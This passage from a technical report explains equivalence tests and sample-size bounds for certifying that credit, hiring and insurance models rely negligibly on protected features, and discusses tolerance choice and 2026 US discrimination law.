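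To avoid the normal approximation, Liu and Gandy use the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. For a sample compared with a known distribution,

true distance ≤ observed distance + sampling error,

where the sampling error is the distance between the sample and the population it came from. A bootstrap estimates a value γ that the sampling error exceeds only 5% of the time. The model passes if

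observed distance + γ < Δ.

If the true distance is Δ or more, a pass requires the sampling error to exceed γ, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The argument holds for small tolerances too, because it doesn't assume that the observed distance is normally distributed.

This test has lower power because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the whole sampling error makes the distance look smaller. For a single number, the loss of power is modest. The rule amounts to requiring a 95% interval inside the tolerance instead of a 90% one, so a perfectly neutral credit model would need 263 pairs for 80% power instead of 214.

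The tolerance needed to pass can be much larger for a function than for a single number. Suppose the sampling error has 100 independent components, each with a standard error of s. Its total size exceeds 11.2s in 5% of samples, so γ is 11.2s. Even if a model's true distance is zero, its observed distance will be about 10s, so it has a better than even chance of passing only if the tolerance is above about 21s. Many kernels give most of their weight to a few components, which reduces the tolerance needed. With two samples, the test has to allow for the sampling error in both.

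In Liu and Gandy's simulations, the bootstrap test controlled the rate of false passes at every tolerance they tried, but it had less power than the normal version. They repeated each experiment only 100 times, so a true error rate of 5% could easily appear as 2% or 9%. The results can therefore reveal a large excess of false passes but not a small one.

### Guarantees for one model and for all models

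Most proofs for these tests apply to one fixed model as the sample grows. They show that if the model's true distance equals the tolerance, the false-pass rate eventually settles at 5% or less. This guarantee, called pointwise error control, does not establish how large the sample must be, and the required size can differ from one model to another.

Uniform error control is stronger than pointwise control because it requires a single sample size that keeps the false-pass rate near or below 5% for every unacceptable model. Liu and Gandy say that uniform control is generally preferable, but they prove only pointwise control, as does most of the literature on equivalence tests.

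In the test of a squared mean, for example, the false-pass rate at any fixed noise level falls towards 5% as the sample grows. But at any sample size, there is some noise level that puts the tolerance about 1.5 standard errors from zero, where the rate is about 16%.

Rare differences create a larger gap between the two guarantees, even for a deterministic model. Suppose switching the sex field changes the score by the full 100 points for 1 applicant in 10,000 and has no effect on anyone else. The root mean square is exactly 1 point, so the model should not pass. But a random sample of 10,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including no one affected, in which case every observed difference is zero and the model passes. With 100,000 applicants, that chance is about 0.005%.

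A larger sample solves the problem here because scores run only from 0 to 100. Below a certain frequency, an effect can't produce a root mean square of 1 point, so the auditor can choose a sample size that works for every model. Insurance premiums have no natural upper limit. However many profiles the auditor tests, a rarer and larger difference could keep the root mean square at the tolerance and still be likely to be missing from the sample.

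## Rare inputs, subgroups and sample size

If a protected feature makes no difference for anyone in a random sample, it may still make a difference in rare cases outside the sample. But the sample limits how common those cases can be. This limit is easiest to derive for the flip share, the proportion of applicants whose decision changes when the sex field changes.

### What a sample with no flips shows

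Let p be the true flip share. A random pair does not flip with probability 1 − p, so n independent pairs contain no flips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. To show that the flip share is below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 pairs without a flip.

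Drug-safety specialists use the same bound, the "rule of 3", for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Using this bound amounts to an equivalence test whose null hypothesis is that the flip share is at least 0.1%. The calculation is exact, so it avoids the problems of the normal approximation. If all the observed differences are zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, and an ordinary bootstrap or t-based interval shrinks to the single point zero, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. The model would then pass TOST at any tolerance, however few pairs the auditor had tested.

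A rule that allows no flips can fail a good model because of a single flip. The audit plan can instead allow a few flips and keep the same 5% limit on false passes by using a larger sample.

| Flips allowed | Pairs needed | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.01% | Chance of passing if it is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 99.9% | 57% |

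The auditor has to choose the row in advance, because moving down the table after seeing a flip would give a bad model several chances to pass.

### Bounds for any output between 0 and 1

Scores can differ by any amount, so counting flips is not enough to bound an average difference. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for independent measurements that always lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 95%,

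true mean < sample mean + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

This holds at every sample size and for every model, a uniform guarantee that most tests of a norm lack. But it requires many pairs. With 2,995 pairs and no flips, the bound on the flip share is 2.2%, more than 20 times the exact bound. Reaching 0.1% would take about 1.5 million pairs.

The inequality is loose here because its margin must cover the most variable case, a measurement that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Measurements of rare flips vary much less. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance to narrow the margin, but they keep a term that depends on the possible range, even when every observed difference is zero. In one standard version, that term is about 0.29% with 2,995 pairs.

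For the credit model, the auditor multiplies the margin by the range of the measurement. Absolute differences range from 0 to 100 points, so showing that their mean is below 1 point takes about 15,000 pairs, even if every observed difference is zero. Squared differences range from 0 to 10,000, so showing that the root mean square difference is below 1 point takes about 150 million pairs.

If every observed difference is exactly zero, the 3/n bound does better. It implies that at most about 3/n of applicants have any difference. Since no difference can exceed 100 points, the mean absolute difference is below about 300/n and the mean squared difference is below about 30,000/n. Bringing these limits down to 1 takes about 300 pairs for the mean absolute difference and 30,000 for the mean squared difference.

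### Effects too rare for random sampling

Suppose a model relies on sex for 1 applicant in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 pairs has about a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including no affected applicants. A pass would be correct, because the true flip share is a tenth of the 0.1% tolerance. But a lender with a million applicants a year would still treat 100 of them differently because of their sex. The auditor needs about 30,000 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one affected applicant.

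A clean sample is also weaker evidence when the effect is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful output, one twice the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

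Searching for harmful output can take much less effort than sampling prompts at random. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers run a red-team campaign to try to provoke harmful output, and they succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. Random sampling would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model produced harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

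An auditor who finds flips by searching can still estimate how common they are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, do this for language models solving variations of school mathematics problems. Most of the failures came from a few input values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random inputs, then repeatedly shifts the sampling towards values that have caused failures. To correct for the oversampling, it weights each result by

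(probability of the input in the target population) / (probability of the input under the new sampling plan).

This is called importance sampling, and in the best case it cut the number of queries needed for a given precision by a factor of 156. It does not solve the problem of finding the first failure, because the algorithm leaves the sampling plan unchanged when a round of sampling finds none. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures.

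An auditor who knows which group to sample can find a rare effect with fewer applicants. If all the affected applicants belong to a group that makes up 1% of the total, and the effect occurs in 1 in 100 of that group, a random sample of 299 of its members has a 95% chance of including at least one affected applicant.

### Why a sample cannot bound the maximum

A certificate on the maximum paired difference has to cover every possible profile, including those that almost never occur. Random sampling cannot provide such a certificate without further assumptions.

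Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of passing any model in which switching sex changes some profile's score by more than 1 point. Suppose also that one model ignores sex, and a second is identical except that it adds 100 points to the "male" version of one profile. The auditor can tell them apart only by querying that profile. If inputs are continuous, there is always some profile that the auditor has no chance of querying. If the models differ only on such a profile, they pass equally often. The second model passes at most 5% of the time, so the model that ignores sex does too.

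If the number of possible profiles is finite, the perfect model's chance of passing is at most 5% plus the share of profiles the auditor can test. An application form with ten questions and five answers to each allows about 9.8 million profiles. If the auditor tests a million of them, the perfect model's chance of passing is at most about 15%.

In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2022) prove a similar limit for training procedures. They call a procedure stable if removing one training example changes a prediction by more than ε with probability at most δ. The null hypothesis is that the procedure is unstable, so the test is an equivalence test in the sense drug regulators use.

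Their simplest test splits the data into κ separate datasets, trains the model with and without one example on each, and counts the changes larger than ε. When κ is small enough that only a count of zero can lead to a pass, the chance of passing is

α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ,

where δ* is the true probability of a large change. Kim and Barber prove that no test that is valid for every procedure and every data distribution can do better than this formula, however cleverly it reuses the data. With α and δ both at 10% and enough data for only one dataset, even a perfectly stable procedure passes just 11% of the time. It needs 22 datasets to be sure of passing. With α at 5% and δ at 0.1%, it needs 2,995, the same number as in the flip test.

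The proof also relies on a hidden change to a stable procedure. The altered procedure goes wrong whenever the data include one particular value that the test has no chance of encountering, and the proof then gives that value a small probability in the population. A valid test must rarely pass the altered procedure, but it can seldom distinguish it from the original. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the result to finite sets of inputs and limited computing. They conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only certification method that is always valid.

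The analogy with a model audit is inexact because Kim and Barber's difficulty is a shortage of training data, while an auditor of one trained model can usually run more queries. With enough queries, the auditor can bound the flip share, but not the maximum unless they can check every profile or know something about the model.

Knowing that the paired difference changes smoothly with the other inputs can help an auditor bound its maximum. Suppose income is the only other input, and the paired difference changes by at most 0.001 points per dollar. If the auditor tests every $1,000 from $0 to $200,000, every income in that range is within $500 of a tested one, so the true maximum is at most 0.5 points above the largest observed difference. This takes 201 pairs. A grid that fine over ten inputs would take about 10²³ pairs, and the smoothness assumption fails for any model with sharp cut-offs,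 such as a decision tree.

Formal verification replaces the assumption with a proof based on the model's code and parameters. In a linear model with no interaction terms, the paired difference is the same for every profile, so checking the coefficient on sex is enough. For a decision tree, a program can check every combination of branches. Exact verification of a large neural network can take too long to be practical, and an outside auditor with only query access cannot attempt formal verification.

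### When every subgroup has to pass

A bound for all applicants can hide a large effect in a small group. If the overall flip share is below 0.1%, the share in a group that makes up 1% of applicants could still be almost 10%. A sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 members of that group, and even if none of those 30 pairs flips, the upper bound for the group is 9.5%.

If the certificate claims that every group passes, the auditor can test each group at the 5% level without correction, as with several protected features. But the power to certify all the groups falls as their number grows. With ten independent groups and 80% power in each, all ten pass only about 11% of the time.

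To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 97.8% power. For a neutral credit model, this increases the required sample from 214 pairs per group to about 387. A random sample of all applicants would need about 38,700 people to include 387 from a group that makes up 1% of applicants, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

How best to divide the sample among groups depends on the claim. For a comparison between two groups, Singh and colleagues recommend sample sizes proportional to each group's standard deviation. To certify every group with equal power in each test, sample sizes must instead be proportional to the variance, so a group whose paired differences have twice the standard deviation needs four times as many pairs.

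By contrast, adding groups can make a certificate easier to get when the audit tests a single null of zero disparity in all groups. Tang and colleagues issue their certificate when they cannot reject that null. They compare one combined statistic with a threshold that rises with the number of groups, from 3.84 for one group to 18.3 for ten. Suppose one group has a true disparity of three standard errors. A test of that group alone misses the disparity about 15% of the time. Adding nine independent groups with no disparity raises the miss rate to about 50%.

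An auditor also cannot test groups that never appear in the sample. At most 1/u groups can each make up a share u or more of the population, and n draws miss each one with probability at most (1 − u)ⁿ, so the chance of missing at least one is at most (1/u)(1 − u)ⁿ. With 3,000 draws, the auditor can be 95% confident that the sample includes every group larger than about 0.29% of applicants. *CITE* (2026) uses a bound of this form for a language model's possible answers, and its bound holds no matter when sampling stops.

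### Certifying many subgroups at once

Often some groups pass and others do not, so the auditor wants to publish a list of the groups that passed. Testing each group separately at the 5% level is then no longer enough. If ten independent groups are all exactly at the tolerance, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one is about 40%.

Cherian and Candès use a bootstrap to give every group a confidence bound, with all the bounds holding at once:

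1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. Calculate how far each group's average moves, and scale the movement according to the group's size.
3. Record the largest scaled movement across all groups.
4. Repeat hundreds of times, find the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, and convert it back into a margin for each group.

This is less conservative than dividing the 5% equally among the groups, because the averages of overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together. The second step includes scaling because the averages of tiny groups vary widely and would otherwise give every group a huge margin. Cherian and Candès first tried a simple scaling, which made the bounds useless for all but the largest groups, and then developed one that also gives useful bounds for smaller groups.

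The method was designed for differences in a model's performance between groups. To certify that a model's reliance on a protected feature is negligible, an auditor could use the paired difference as the measurement and zero as the reference value.

One experiment checked prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. It tested them on 1,275 overlapping ranges of a single input and showed, with 95% confidence, that they contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of length 2.

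Another experiment used a linear model whose errors grow with its input. The auditor tried to certify every range of the input in which the mean squared error was below 0.5. The table compares yes-or-no certificates with the improved confidence bounds. Both methods had a target error rate of 10%. "Eligible" ranges are those whose true mean squared error was below 0.5.

| Records | Yes-or-no: any false certificate | Yes-or-no: eligible ranges certified | Bounds: any wrong bound | Bounds: eligible ranges certified |
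|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5% | 14.5% | 16% | 14.9% |
| 400 | 10% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| 1,600 | 6.5% | 70.9% | 12% | 74.3% |

The bounds certified slightly more ranges, but their error rate exceeded its target in small samples. Cherian and Candès prove only that the error rate reaches its target as the sample grows. Even with 1,600 records, both methods missed more than a quarter of the eligible ranges.

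Certification was much harder when the true value was close to the standard. For the prediction intervals, the yes-or-no method certified only 6.2% of the ranges that truly had at least 90% coverage, even with 1,600 records.

### The price of tolerance

A tolerance can greatly increase the sample needed to compare whole distributions. Suppose a shopping site recommends one of a million products, and an auditor wants to know whether the mix of recommendations changes when the user's sex changes. The auditor could add up the absolute change in each product's probability, which gives a total from 0 to 2.

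Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculate how many samples this kind of comparison needs when there are k categories. The auditor must tell distributions within ε₁ of each other from those at least ε₂ apart, with a small chance of error either way. If one distribution is known, a sufficient number is, up to a constant factor,

√k/ε₂² + k × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

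With no tolerance, ε₁ is zero and the second term disappears, so for a fixed ε₂ the number of samples needed is proportional to √k. If ε₁ is instead half of ε₂, the best possible method needs a number of samples proportional to k/log k. For a million products, √k is 1,000 and k/log k is about 72,000. If both distributions are unknown, as they would be in this audit, the requirement is k^(2/3), or 10,000, without a tolerance and again about 72,000 with a tolerance. These figures leave out constant factors, so they describe only how the requirement grows with k.

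Repeated results are informative only when the null is exact. If all million products are equally likely, two recommendations match once in a million times, so extra matches show that the distribution is uneven. If the site recommends one product an extra 1% of the time, the distance from the even distribution is only about 0.02, but matches become about 100 times as common. If the site instead recommends only half of the products, each equally often, the distance is 1, but matches only double. An auditor who counts matches would rank the small change as worse than the large one. To measure the distance, the auditor has to learn much more about the individual probabilities.

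When one distribution is known, a test can allow a very small tolerance, up to roughly 1/√k, without needing extra samples. If k is a million products, that tolerance is about 0.001, which is probably too strict for most audits.

The sample size required for the average of a paired difference depends on the variance of that difference, not on the number of possible profiles. An auditor who can state the concern as one number, such as the average price of the recommended products, therefore avoids most of the extra sampling.

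### Audits that stop early

Auditors who collect data gradually want to stop once the answer is clear. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test in which an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that a model treats two groups differently. Each round compares one person's output from each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the gambler's money by

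1 + λ × (output for group 0 − output for group 1).

The gambler chooses λ from earlier results. If the groups have equal averages, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every round and declare the model unfair if the money reaches $20.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeating an ordinary test after each batch of data. The repeated test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Lowering the significance level for each new batch controlled false alarms when the data were stable, but usually made detection slower than with betting.

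They also give a version with a tolerance, whose null hypothesis is that the gap is at most ε. Both versions can only prove a violation.

To certify a model, the gambler has to bet against the equivalence null, which here is that the flip share is at least 0.1%. The gambler can stake half the money on each pair not flipping. Each pair without a flip then multiplies the money by about 1.0005, and each flip halves it. If the true flip share is 0.1% or more, these bets do not favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is again at most 5%. With no flips, the money reaches $20 and the model passes after 5,987 pairs. Each flip adds about 1,385 pairs to the number needed.

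Staking everything on each pair would reduce the requirement to 2,995 pairs, but a single flip would leave the gambler with nothing. With the smaller stake, the audit needs more pairs when there are no flips, but it can continue after a flip.

### The population behind the certificate

All these certificates, except a bound on the maximum, apply to a particular mix of profiles. A certificate can carry over to a second lender in a weaker form if the auditor can bound how much the two populations differ. For example, if no kind of profile is more than 20 times as common at the second lender as at the first, a bound of 0.1% on the flip share at the first lender becomes a bound of 2% at the second.

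Reweighting can correct for a known difference between the sample and the target population. Chugg and colleagues weight each result by the profile's frequency in the target population divided by its chance of entering the sample. In their analysis, the expected length of the audit grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. Every kind of person in the target population must also have some chance of selection, because reweighting can't make up for a group that the sample excludes.

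Singh and colleagues advise auditors who cannot sample the target population at random to limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. Even a random sample of a lender's past applicants may be too narrow. If the lender's advertising or reputation has discouraged some people from applying, its records contain few profiles like theirs, so a certificate based on those records provides little assurance about how the model would treat them.

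## Choosing the tolerance

An equivalence test limits false passes only for effects at or beyond the tolerance, Δ. Suppose a lender approves scores of 60 and above, and its model adds 3 points to every "male" version of a profile. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model correctly passes. But if the "female" scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, half of the applicants would get a loan when marked "female" and 58% when marked "male". The sex field would decide the outcome for about 8 applicants in 100.

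A stricter tolerance protects more people but requires more data. The table uses the same bell curve for the decisions. For the pairs, it assumes a neutral model, paired differences with a standard deviation of 5, and 80% power.

| Tolerance in points | Decisions that change if every score moves by the full tolerance | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 54 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 214 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 857 |
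| 0.1 | 0.3% | 21,400 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of pairs the test needs, so a firm that pays for its own audit has a reason to argue for a larger tolerance, even though the cost of an audit is not evidence that an effect is harmless.

### Where tolerances come from

An auditor can derive the tolerance from the harm it would allow. If the sex field may change at most 1 decision in 100, the table's assumptions give a tolerance of about 0.38 points, which takes about 1,500 pairs to test. This calculation assumes that every score moves by the same amount. When the differences vary as widely as the credit model's do, many more decisions can change for the same average difference, so it is safer to set the tolerance on the share of decisions that flip. Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 100 is acceptable, but people can debate that without statistical training.

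By convention, drug regulators accept a generic as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its blood levels to the original drug's lies entirely between 80% and 125%. Because 1.25 is 1/0.8, the result doesn't depend on which product is in the denominator. The whole interval has to fit, so the observed ratio must fall in a narrower range, between about 0.87 and 1.15 if the standard error is 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. This convention is about the amount of drug in the blood, so it doesn't justify allowing a 20% gap in hiring or lending.

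For prices, a regulator might cap the average gap at a percentage of the premium. A 5% cap allows a gap of $60 on a $1,200 premium and $200 on a $4,000 one, so the customers who pay the most can face the largest gap in dollars. The percentage is also open to dispute, and Huang and Hooker apply two tolerances in their audit of car insurers.

An auditor can also start from earlier studies. For a hiring model, the tolerance could be some fraction of the gap that researchers have measured among human recruiters, although doing better than biased recruiters is a low standard. Researchers also often state tolerances in standard deviations, as *Auditing a Moving Target* did with its limit of 0.20. For the lender above, that limit equals 3 points, which was enough to change 8 decisions in 100.

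### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known tolerance in US discrimination policy is the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, adverse impact is indicated when a disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of an advantaged group. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.74, which is below the threshold. The ratio measures group disparity, so a ratio of 0.8 or higher is no evidence about whether a model relies on the protected feature.

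Four federal agencies introduced the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers deserved attention. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to prove that the test was related to the job, so employers had a reason to stay above the threshold.

Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that software developers have mistaken the four-fifths rule of thumb for the law. The Guidelines disclaim its use for resolving individual complaints. Courts usually rely on significance tests, often together with some measure of the size of the gap, so they can find a disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths and reject a claim when it is below. Even when the statistics are convincing, the employer can still try to justify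 the practice.

The ratio is also wrong in some cases, in both directions, partly because it doesn't account for chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have suggested discrimination against men. They call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm. But even there, a 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.01, so an auditor using Huang and Hooker's three verdicts would find the results inconclusive for both firms.

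If two groups of 100 applicants each had the same true hiring rate of 25%, the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher would fall below four-fifths more than a third of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, the observed ratio would still meet the four-fifths threshold in about a quarter of samples. Under the standard for generic drugs, an employer would have to show that the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. If both true rates were 25%, the employer would need about 1,030 applicants per group for an 80% chance of passing.

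According to Raghavan and Kim, many developers test a model, remove the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it satisfies the ratio. The result holds only for the data they used, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta. A firm can also improve its ratio by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data. A model that selects people at random passes too, although it is useless for hiring.

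There are still reasons to compare selection rates against a fixed number. In a very large sample almost any gap is statistically significant, so a test also needs a threshold for the size of the gap. Raghavan and Kim add that selection rates can be compared without knowing who would have done the job well, so past discrimination in performance records cannot distort the comparison. The comparison also pushes firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. And if the number is published in advance, a firm cannot pick it to suit its results. Raghavan and Kim would keep such tests in audits, add measures of accuracy for each group, and leave firms that pass open to later claims.

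### Ratios and differences can disagree

After deciding how strict to be, an auditor must still choose whether to limit a ratio or a difference. The first two columns of this table come from Raghavan and Kim's examples of a very selective employer and an unselective one.

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 | 0.99 |
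| 90% and 73% | 17 points | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The first employer fails the four-fifths test and the second passes, although the second employer's gap affects far more applicants. A tolerance of 5 percentage points reverses both results.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derive the link between the two measures:

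1 − ratio = difference / larger rate.

When both rates are low, a small difference between them can put their ratio far from 1. In their example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high risk. The difference is 1 point, but Black defendants face twice the risk of a false label. Since no rate can exceed 1, limiting how far the ratio is from 1 also limits the difference. But a limit on the difference does not limit the ratio, so a 5-point tolerance would accept an employer that hires 4% of men and no women.

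Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. When they asked five teams why they had used differences, all five said that earlier papers had done so. But unlike the difference, the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The last column of the table shows that changing which one is counted reverses the verdict on both employers.

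Ratio tolerances also require larger samples when selection rates are low. To show that a ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25 when the groups' true rates are equal, an auditor needs about 340 people per group at a selection rate of 50% and about 16,900 at 2%. An audit plan for a rare outcome should probably set both kinds of limit and calculate the ratio on the harmful outcome.

### The law in December 2026

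US employment law has two theories of discrimination that roughly match the report's two quantities. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, which is close to reliance. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group, which is a group disparity. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, a disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

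The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*). In its view, the Guidelines impose liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, which pressures employers to make decisions based on race. The office would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related.

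A tolerance on group disparity can favor a model that relies on the protected feature. As with the concern about race-based correction, the hypothetical Lender B removed a 16-point disparity by adding 16 points for women.

Former agency leaders dispute the opinion in a reply that Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarizes. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two theories as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion does not bind courts or repeal the 1991 statute.

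The four-fifths ratio is nevertheless losing its official status. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its own part, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had reached the White House for review. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

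Colorado also narrowed its AI law in May 2026, replacing its 2024 AI Act before the act took effect. The new statute, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado General Assembly), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Colorado's demands on insurers come from a separate insurance law.

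New York City's 2023 rules for hiring tools require auditors to calculate impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, but set no ratio that a tool must reach. Raghavan and Kim point out that an audit under the city's law does not protect an employer from a later discrimination claim. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them, but it doesn't set a numerical tolerance either. A firm that wants an equivalence certificate in these places therefore has to justify its own tolerance.

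### When no reliance is acceptable

Many people would reject any tolerance for explicit use of race or sex. Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination "because of" a protected trait, and the Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" as requiring a but-for cause, meaning the outcome would have been different without the trait. A decision that flips when only the race field changes closely fits that description. If an employer screens 100,000 applicants with a model whose flip share is certified to be below 0.1%, nearly 100 people could still lose a job opportunity because of their race. Each of them could object that the law does not allow employers a 0.1% tolerance.

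A passed test can even help prove the violation. With 10,000 pairs, the credit model's average difference had a 90% interval of 0.22 to 0.38 points. The model passed because this interval is well inside the tolerance of 1 point, but the interval is also entirely above zero. If an employer used such a model to score job applicants, the passed test would be evidence that the model favors men.

No finite test can show that an effect is exactly zero. If the tolerance were zero, the equivalence test could never pass a model, because an interval of any width would extend beyond it. Corliss, Brown and colleagues (2022) go further in *The Most Difference in Means*, writing that nobody has ever shown a zero effect to exist in the real world.

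That claim is too strong for software, because the race field has exactly zero effect on a model that never receives it in any form. The reply is right about tests on a sample, but it only addresses what an auditor can prove. An employer's small reliance on race doesn't become lawful because it is hard to detect.

Where the law forbids any use of the feature, the tolerance can still serve as a detection limit. For a deterministic model, a single pair with different scores proves that the model uses the feature, so the model should fail. If 2,995 random pairs show no difference, the auditor can report that any reliance affects fewer than 0.1% of applicants, without suggesting that 0.1% would be acceptable.

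For random outputs, the rule must require the interval to lie inside the tolerance and include zero. If the credit model's scores were random, it would pass this rule with 500 pairs, where the interval was −0.07 to 0.67, and fail it with 10,000. Failing is the right result under such a law. A firm with a small real effect would prefer 500 pairs, so the regulator should set the sample size.

### Tolerances chosen after seeing the data

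Suppose the lender sees the interval from 100 pairs, −0.52 to 1.12 points, and then announces a tolerance of 1.2. The claim that the average difference is below 1.2 points is still well supported, because Koobs and Koning's 95% guarantee covers any tolerance beyond the end of the interval farther from zero. But the lender can no longer credibly call the effect negligible, because nobody had judged 1.2 points to be harmless before the lender saw the result.

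The 95% guarantee also doesn't cover choosing a measure after seeing the results. A lender that calculates ten measures and reports only the one with the smallest bound will understate the effect more than 5% of the time.

Reporting the smallest passing tolerance avoids the argument over motives. Zhao, Caffo and Ewen (2019), in *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound*, call it the B-value, by analogy with the p-value. Corliss and colleagues propose a Bayesian version. For the credit audit with 100 pairs, it gives almost the same figure, about 1.1 points. In their example, two scientists who disagree about what is negligible read the same published bound and agree on the results that pass the stricter threshold. They add that a scientist's own threshold may become stricter over the years.

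Two papers from 2026 report bounds in this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether giving the old and new versions of a language model the same facts brought their scores for research proposals closer together. The gap closed by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.039 to 0.158. They report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more, the upper end of the 90% interval, instead of reporting "no significant effect". A test that separated the content of the facts from their format excludes effects of 0.174 or more.

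Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight language models could tell when an experimenter had altered their internal computation. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model's report ranks a real alteration above a sham one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC across 11,216 paired trials was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The p-value was under 0.0001, so the data would probably support a tighter bound of about 0.11 points. Such a bound applies only to the measure tested. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, yet its stated confidence separated real alterations from shams with an AUROC of 0.647.

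Zhao and colleagues also propose calculating the tolerance from the data, which is riskier. Their "empirical equivalence bound" is the tolerance at which a perfectly neutral model would pass with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It is a multiple of the standard error, so a noisier study gets a wider tolerance. In the credit example, the bound is about 1.65 points with 100 pairs and about 0.23 with 10,000. The procedure declares the model equivalent in the smaller study but not in the larger one, even though the observed mean is the same. Schuirmann found the same flaw in the power approach. With 25 pairs, the procedure would declare a model with a true effect of 2 points equivalent about 73% of the time. The B-value is worth reporting, but the empirical bound should not decide whether a model passes.

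### Small changes that add up

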